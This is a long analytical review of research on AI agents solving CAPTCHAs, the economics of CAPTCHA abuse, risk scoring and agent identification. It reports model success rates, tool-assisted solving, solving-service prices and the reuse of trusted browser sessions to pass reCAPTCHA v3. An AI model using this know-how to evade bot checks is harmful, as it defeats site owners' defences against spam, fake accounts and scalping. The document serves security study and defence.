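By the paper's figures, Gemini 3 Flash solved one of these puzzles for every 46 cents spent. That is at least 23 times the price of a human solving service, so an abuser would do better to pay people. The paper calls automated attacks financially ruinous whatever the budget, which fits GPT-5.2 but overstates the cost of using Gemini 3 Flash.

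The success rates are low partly because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. The results are therefore weak evidence about CAPTCHAs in general, but puzzles selected against one model also stopped several others.

The researchers also gave Gemini 3 Flash a hint for each puzzle type, written by another model that had read the puzzle's code, including the part that checks the answers. This raised the average success rate from 3.2% to 6.4%. Almost all of the increase came from one type, in which the solver clicks red dots as they appear, where success rose from 15% to 100%. Most other types hardly changed. The test shows that some of these puzzles are hard only because the agent doesn't know what to do, although an ordinary abuser would not have the code used to write the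 hints.

*COGNITION* tested a redesigned version of a puzzle that models already solved. Solvers had to click each of an animal's visible eyes to within 15 pixels, rather than choose the squares containing the animal. The success rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from over 90% to zero. The abstract stresses this drop, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23.3% and Qwen3-VL 20.0%. An attacker can use the best model, so the relevant success rate is 23.3% per try, or about 55% within three independent tries. The researchers argue that people find eyes easily, but they did not test how many people can click them this precisely, for instance on a phone.

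Zhang and colleagues made video CAPTCHAs that can't be solved from any single screenshot. The videos show moving dots, some of which form text, an object or a walking figure. The shape is visible only because its dots move differently from those around it. People chose the correct answer from six options 99.6% of the time, while the best agent did so 16.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

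A website could not use the test in this form, because a bot that guesses would pass one time in six. Requiring three correct rounds would cut that to about 0.5%, and 98.8% of people would still pass if their mistakes are independent. The study tested only general agents, so a program written to compare consecutive video frames might still solve the puzzle.

### Right answers and valid movements

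An agent can find the right answer but enter it in a way that gives it away. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", built a simulator to separate these two problems. In its static version, only the final answer counts. In the dynamic version, the simulator also checks the actions that led to it, for example whether the agent really dragged a piece into place and whether each change on the page followed the puzzle's rules:

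success = (answer is correct) × (actions pass the checks)

Each bracket equals 1 or 0, so a correct answer with invalid actions fails. The table compares the five strongest of the eight models on the eight puzzle types found in both versions.

| Model | Answer only | Answer and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
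| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 5.0% |

The model that ranked first when only answers were scored fell to third place. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 98.25% to 10% on a puzzle that involves sliding a piece into line.

Some of the smaller differences must be noise. GPT-5.4's success rate on a tile-restoring puzzle rose from 36.5% to 50.25% with an added check, even though such a check can only turn a success into a failure. In another test, Song and colleagues surrounded the CAPTCHA with distracting web content, and GPT-5.4's success rate on the sliding puzzle rose from 68.5% to 100%, though distractions are unlikely to help. The falls of 26 to 64 percentage points for the three leading models are probably too large and consistent to be due to chance.

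Making the puzzles themselves harder, with tighter tolerances and more confusing pictures, also lowered Claude Opus 4.6's average success rate on five types from 97.75% to 62%. No other model exceeded 37% on the harder puzzles.

The main results do not include a human score. People also drag pieces clumsily and click in odd places, so a check that rejects three quarters of an agent's correct answers might reject some correct human answers too. The simulator does not reproduce a commercial service, which may combine the puzzle with a background risk score.

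### Seeing the target but missing it

Across these studies, agents mostly recognise what is in a picture. They have more trouble locating it exactly, judging how far it has been rotated, and keeping track of a puzzle over several moves.

*Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026), from Bern University of Applied Sciences, provides the clearest example of trouble with location. Fehrensen and Hubler collected CAPTCHAs from websites that don't use JavaScript because many of their visitors disable it to avoid tracking. Without JavaScript, these sites cannot observe mouse movements, so they depend on the puzzle alone.

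In one of these puzzles, the visitor has to click the only circle with a gap among many closed ones. Grok 4.20 described its target correctly as a cyan ring in the lower middle of the picture but gave coordinates too far away to count. Over ten puzzles with a tolerance of 30 pixels, Grok succeeded once and GPT-4o twice, and on average they missed by about 100 pixels. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all ten, with an average error of 2 to 4 pixels, but took 44 to 88 seconds per puzzle. A conventional image-processing program, which finds circles and scans each outline for a gap, also solved all ten and took 1.4 seconds. (GPT-4o dates from 2024. Fehrensen and Hubler used it because newer OpenAI models did not let them fix a setting that controls randomness.)

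*COGNITION* describes similar errors by GPT-5, which named icons in the right order but clicked 40 to 300 pixels away from them. In another example, which fits this explanation less well, the model had to follow a road and place a dot at its end. Its written answer placed the end of the road in the lower part of the picture, and it clicked there, 895 pixels from the top, while the target was 235 pixels from the top. The click matched the written answer, so the model seems to have followed the wrong road rather than missed a point it had identified correctly.

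Errors on the dice puzzles came from misreading the dice rather than from arithmetic. In one case, GPT-5 added six subtotals correctly to get 92, but the true total was 69. It had probably counted numbers on the sides of the dice as well as the tops. Giving the model two solved examples made it worse at one type of puzzle. When asked to find a bridge, it described the picture from one of the examples, a street festival at night, and concluded that there was no bridge.

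AI agents also have trouble with rotation. Fehrensen and Hubler tested a CAPTCHA in which the visitor turns a round piece of a photograph in steps of 45 degrees until it matches the ring around it. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven out of ten puzzles in an average of 67 seconds, while GPT-4o and Grok solved one each. Guessing among the eight possible answers would solve 1.25 out of ten on average. A classical script solved all ten and took 0.006 seconds per puzzle.

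The script needs no idea of what the photograph shows. It measures how the picture changes along the edge of the disc and along the inner edge of the ring, then looks for the turn s at which the two sequences a and b agree best:

maximise over s: Σ a(θ) · b(θ + s)

where θ runs around the circle. Suppose the ring gives the values 1, 5, 2, 0 and the disc 2, 0, 1, 5. Without a turn, the sum of the products is 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4. After a half turn, the disc reads 1, 5, 2, 0, and the sum is 1 + 25 + 4 + 0 = 30, the highest of the four possible values.

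Fehrensen and Hubler then let the models call such programs as tools. On the open circles, GPT-4o's score rose from 20% to 100% and Grok's from 10% to 100%. For a simple geometric puzzle, the tool can supply the coordinates. This contradicts *COGNITION*, which argues that tools cannot help a model that fails to find the right coordinates, and that the model's performance without tools therefore sets an upper limit on the agent's.

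Agents did not always accept a tool's correct answer. In one rotation puzzle, the best alignment was at about 129 degrees, and the script correctly proposed 135, the nearest permitted answer. Gemini rejected it as still looking slightly wrong. According to Help Net Security, Gemini lost a fifth of its score through such decisions, while GPT-4o and Grok accepted the script's answers and solved every puzzle.

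These weaknesses are also shrinking in newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved over 97% of the static alignment puzzles in *HLL*, but only 55.5% of the puzzles that required clicking icons in order. A website that relies on agents' poor aim may have to change its puzzles with each generation of models, and the puzzles offer little protection if a short conventional program can already solve them.

### A failure in Anthropic's records

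Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a press account of a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. A restricted-access Claude model had to pick the shape that did not match the others. It reviewed the same images repeatedly, doubted its conclusions and took so long that the challenge expired. At one point it also failed to notice that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

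The case shows that a very capable model can still get stuck on a simple puzzle, but one transcript is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a game made up of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. The studies described here did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

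## Whether a CAPTCHA prevents abuse

A solver's success rate only partly determines how much spam or how many fake accounts a website gets. An abuser may keep using a poor solver if attempts cost almost nothing, or give up on a perfect one if each success costs more than it earns. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise of the CAPTCHA as economic rather than cryptographic, meaning that the task should take a person little effort but be expensive to automate.

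### The abuser's sum

Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the share of attempts that succeed, and v what one success is worth to the abuser, for instance an account, a ticket or a scraped page. He needs 1/p attempts per success on average, so abuse pays as long as

c / p < v

An abuser with several ways of getting past the test will take the cheapest, so his actual cost per success is

min( c₁/p₁, c₂/p₂, … )

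One way to get past a CAPTCHA is to pay a solving service. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, compared seven of these services and found prices from $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs, mostly between $1 and $3. One service, ImageTyperz, passed every trial on the picture puzzles of reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha, and charges about $2 per 1,000, or 0.2 cents per success.

Suppose the abuser also has his own solver, which costs a hypothetical $0.10 per 1,000 attempts. In the live test of advCAPTCHA, adversarial noise cut the bots' pass rate from 76% to 12%. At those rates, 1,000 passes would cost him $0.13 without the noise and $0.83 with it, so he would keep using his own solver. If the noise cut his pass rate to DeepCAPTCHA's limit of 1.5%, 1,000 passes would cost $6.67, and he would switch to the $2 service. Even a perfect perturbation could therefore only raise his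 cost from about 0.01 cents to 0.2 cents per account.

Whether 0.2 cents matters depends on v. A spam comment that earns 0.05 cents on average would no longer be worth posting. A fake account that sells for 5 cents would still be profitable, and 0.2 cents would be negligible to a tout who makes $50 on a concert ticket.

The sum doesn't account for a website's ability to notice and block a visitor who keeps failing. A bot with a 12% pass rate fails about seven times for every success. Once it is blocked, the abuser needs a new network address or identity, which makes each further attempt more expensive.

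The CAPTCHA provider hCaptcha (2026) claims that its customers regularly see total attack volume fall by 70% to 90%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but a fall of that size is plausible if most attacks are worth very little. The harm may fall by much less. If 900 out of 1,000 attacks are worth 0.1 cents each and the other 100 are worth $1 each, stopping the 900 cuts the volume by 90% but the abusers' income by less than 1%.

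### People who solve CAPTCHAs for pay

CAPTCHA-solving services have existed since at least 2010, when the journalist Brian Krebs described Captchabot in Krebs on Security. The service used low-paid workers in China, India and Eastern Europe. It charged $1 for about 1,000 CAPTCHAs, claimed a success rate of at least 80%, and billed only for correct answers. That price is still within the range charged in 2026, although the puzzles have since become much harder for software.

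No perturbation can stop such a service, because noise that defeated the worker would also defeat an ordinary visitor. A website could try a shorter time limit, since several services took 40 to 90 seconds to answer, but that would also shut out slow visitors. It also might not stop CapMonster and Capsolver, which took only 4 to 11 seconds on reCAPTCHA v2 and Cloudflare's Turnstile. Ousat and colleagues take that speed as a sign that software solves the CAPTCHAs.

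Each of the seven solving services got 100 trials on each type of CAPTCHA it offered to solve, and a trial counted as a success only if the CAPTCHA's provider accepted the result. All seven passed every trial on reCAPTCHA v2. Only two offered to solve hCaptcha, and the success rate of one, 2Captcha, dropped to 58% on the harder puzzles. If 2Captcha charges its highest listed price of $2.99 per 1,000 attempts for failures as well, 1,000 successes would cost $5.16. A website can therefore raise an abuser's costs somewhat by choosing a CAPTCHA that few services support, but each success would still cost only about half a cent.

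*Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), by Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, proposed judging CAPTCHAs in purely economic terms, by comparing the market price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. A blog post from the same year, *Economics of CAPTCHA*, quotes their view that a CAPTCHA "adds friction to the attacker's business model" and so reduces the need for heavier defences, which cost more and bother more legitimate users. In January 2012, however, Krebs wrote on Krebs on Security that CAPTCHAs would remain an ineffective way to prevent automated sign-ups for as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day.

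Both can be right about different websites. A forum that attracts only low-value spam may need only a CAPTCHA that slows spammers a little, while a bank or a ticket seller needs other defenses behind the CAPTCHA.

### Whether real attackers compute perturbations

The same economics applies to attacks on machine-learning models in general. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. If an attacker can reach his goal more easily without making the model mislabel anything, they say, the game may leave out something important about the system's security.

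The voice assistant example shows how many conditions a realistic attack may have to meet. Disguising a command is only useful if someone in the room would be suspicious of an undisguised one. The assistant must also carry out the command without replying aloud, because a reply would reveal the attack.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. In a 2023 talk about the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or computing gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these looked different from its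 training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

They also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. An adversarial example aimed at that layer would have no effect if an earlier layer had already blocked the account.

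A database of incidents is limited evidence because it contains only what somebody noticed, understood and reported. As with the stickers on roads, a victim may not be able to tell a computed perturbation from ordinary tampering. Apruzzese and colleagues end their talk by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and say they cannot prove it yet.

Their criticism of how researchers measure cost is easier to support. They reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own work. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past an unknown detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. By the usual measure, the number of queries, the winners'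 attack was more efficient, though an attacker who pays for people's time might well prefer the third-placed team's.

The reply to this criticism is that a defence can be useful without stopping every attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves describe the goal of a defence as raising the bar, and they see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common. The disagreement is then about which routes to defend. Making the cheapest route more expensive raises the price for every attacker, up to that of the next cheapest route, whereas blocking a route that nobody would have taken does not.

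When a CAPTCHA uses adversarial noise, the website computes the gradients and the abuser looks for a cheaper way to get past it. The noise makes software solvers less effective, so it helps as long as software is the cheapest option. The fast answers from some solving services suggest that it often is. If a website made software solvers unusable, abusers would have to pay people to solve the CAPTCHAs, which would help somewhat against spam but very little against ticket touts.

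### Scores that decide before a puzzle appears

Many websites now estimate how likely a visit is to be abusive instead of setting a puzzle. This estimate, called a risk score, is based on signals from the browser, the network and the visitor's behaviour. *Will CAPTCHAs Disappear in the Age of AI Agents?* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, lists signals such as the browser's fingerprint (the combination of settings and features that distinguishes it from others), its cookie history, technical features of the encrypted connection, how often the visitor sends requests, and patterns in typing and clicking.

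Providers keep their formulas secret, but the principle resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by a factor for each signal:

odds of a bot = odds beforehand × P(signal 1 | bot) / P(signal 1 | person) × P(signal 2 | bot) / P(signal 2 | person) × …

Suppose half of all visits come from bots, so the odds that a visitor is a bot start at 1 to 1. If 40% of bots but only 2% of people type with a perfectly even rhythm, such typing raises the odds to 20 to 1. If 20% of bots and 10% of people block cookies, blocked cookies double the odds to 40 to 1, provided the two signals are independent. A visitor who shows both signals then has about a 98% chance of being a bot.

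Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visit from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more suspicious visits and a default threshold of 0.5. AIMultiple notes that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, uses a scale from 1 to 99 and treats scores below 30 as bots. Each website decides how to use the score. It may let a trusted visitor through, refuse a suspicious one, or show a puzzle only when the score is inconclusive. advCAPTCHA similarly showed its noisy pictures only to suspected bots.

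On many visits, adversarial noise makes no difference because no picture appears. Ousat and colleagues searched the landing pages of some 350,000 popular websites for four common CAPTCHA systems and found at least one on 35,786. Two thirds of these used reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzle. Landing pages give only a rough guide to CAPTCHA use, since websites often put CAPTCHAs on their sign-up and login pages instead.

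The solving services did much worse against scores than against puzzles. Their success rates on reCAPTCHA v3 ranged from 0% to 63% and averaged 23%, probably because an answer produced on a service's own computers lacks the history on which the score depends. An attack using the service that reached 63% would still be cheap. At its highest listed price of $3.00 per 1,000 attempts, and again assuming that it charges for failures, 1,000 successes would cost $4.76.

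Scores are also vulnerable to an abuser who reuses a trusted browser session. When Ousat and colleagues ran AI agents in a session that reCAPTCHA v3 already trusted, every login the agents completed scored at least 0.9. If the abuser spends F to obtain that trust and uses it N times, it adds F/N to the cost of each attempt. For example, trust that costs $10 and is used 1,000 times adds one cent per attempt.

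The size of N is the weak point in this argument. Ousat and colleagues made 100 attempts with each combination of agent and language model, on their own test websites. They did not test whether an identity would stay trusted after thousands of fake sign-ups on other people's sites, and a provider that sees the same identity on all those sites could lower its score. They recommend tying trust to a particular device, so that an abuser cannot easily transfer it, and checking for automated use of an otherwise ordinary account. Both measures would reduce N or increase F.

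### A vendor's comparison of five systems

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five systems that try to detect bots without bothering people. Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal, who wrote the comparison, founded the company that sells the top-ranked system, Proof of Human.

The test used simple scripts, tools that take over a real browser, and AI agents. Each kind of bot did five tasks, such as filling in a sign-up form or writing a product review, ten times each, so every system faced 150 sessions. Proof of Human detected about 87% of them. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha came next, followed by FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile, and the lowest rate was 33%.

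Hardy and Agrawal attribute the gap to the signals each system uses. The top three look at behaviour as well as the device, while the last two rely mainly on the device and the network. An AI agent in a real browser has a real device fingerprint, but it may click with perfect precision or type without ever making a correction. A system that detected all the simple scripts and nothing else would have a rate of 33%, which would fit this explanation, though the results do not break the figure down. *FP-Agent* (2026) likewise concludes that behaviour is critical for telling agents from people.

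Each system's 150 sessions were not independent, because they consisted of 15 combinations of bot and task, repeated ten times each. If they had been independent, the true rate behind the 87% would plausibly lie between 81% and 92%. The gap between 87% and 33% is too wide to be due to sampling chance, but the exact figures would probably change with other bots.

Hardy and Agrawal acknowledge that the study also did not measure how often each system mistakes a person for a bot, so a system that blocked everybody would have scored 100%. The bots also did not adapt to the systems, which matters more when one vendor designs the test and knows its own product best. hCaptcha's result is an upper limit, because a session in which it showed a puzzle counted as a detected bot unless the agent solved the puzzle. Many agents refused to try, although most could easily solve it when they did.

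### Agents that identify themselves

All these systems are designed for website owners who want to keep automation out. Many owners now want to let some of it in, such as an agent that books a trip for a customer. Browserbase, a company that promotes a way for such agents to identify themselves, argues that websites should check whether a visitor is trustworthy instead of whether it is human.

It is developing a proposed solution, Web Bot Auth, with Cloudflare. The agent's operator signs the agent's requests with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. A bot that copies the name of a well-known agent, which is easy to do, still cannot produce that agent's signature without the secret key.

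A signature proves who operates the agent but not that its purpose is harmless, so the website still has to decide which operators to trust. Signatures also don't stop bots that pretend to be people, because those bots won't sign. Few agents seem to sign now. DataDome's *Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) reports that 80% of AI agents do not properly identify themselves. HUMAN Security (2026) found that the share of agent traffic blocked rose from 8.9% in May to 21% in June. Both companies sell bot detection, and neither figure separates harmful agents from useful ones.

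Castle, a rival vendor, objects that the industry has moved on to agents before solving bot detection, since bot developers still reverse-engineer and bypass many of the major detection systems. This is a reason to add signatures to bot detection rather than replace it with them.

Another proposal would let people prove that they are human. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, together with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify. A website with good reason to believe a visitor is human would issue an anonymous token, which the visitor's browser could then show to other websites. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (2026) explains that the issuer could not see where the visitor uses the token, and the receiving website could not trace it back to the visitor. The article also warns that whoever can issue tokens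 would have power over who counts as human online. As of July 2026, PACT was only a proposal.

### What visitors pay

Every CAPTCHA takes up visitors' time. In the DeepCAPTCHA study, the recommended version took people 15.3 seconds on average, and an estimated 75.1% of them would pass. If those who failed kept trying with the same chance of success, a visitor would need about 20 seconds on average, or more than 5,600 hours for a million visitors. At $15 an hour, that time is worth about 8.5 cents per visitor, over 40 times what a solving service charges an abuser for a typical puzzle.

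CAPTCHAs burden some visitors more than others. People outside the United States have tended to take longer over English-language CAPTCHAs, and blind people have to rely on the spoken versions, which many listeners fail.

Invisible scoring removes the puzzle, but it can give the wrong score to people who use a computer in unusual ways. People who dictate text or let a password manager fill in a form produce no ordinary typing rhythm, and those who navigate by keyboard may not move the mouse at all. They cannot correct the mistake by solving a puzzle, because there isn't one. A website that relies on scores therefore needs another way to let people through, such as email confirmation, and abusers will try to use that too.

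Scoring also reduces visitors' privacy because it works by collecting information about their browser and past activity, whereas a picture puzzle can work without any information about them. In the example with Bayes' rule, a person who blocks cookies starts with odds of 2 to 1 of being a bot. Mozilla's *Firefox's CAPTCHA Detection* describes how the browser counts the CAPTCHAs its users meet, with separate counts for private browsing and for different tracking and cookie settings. It stresses that anyone reporting a statistic on CAPTCHAs has to state which settings it refers to.
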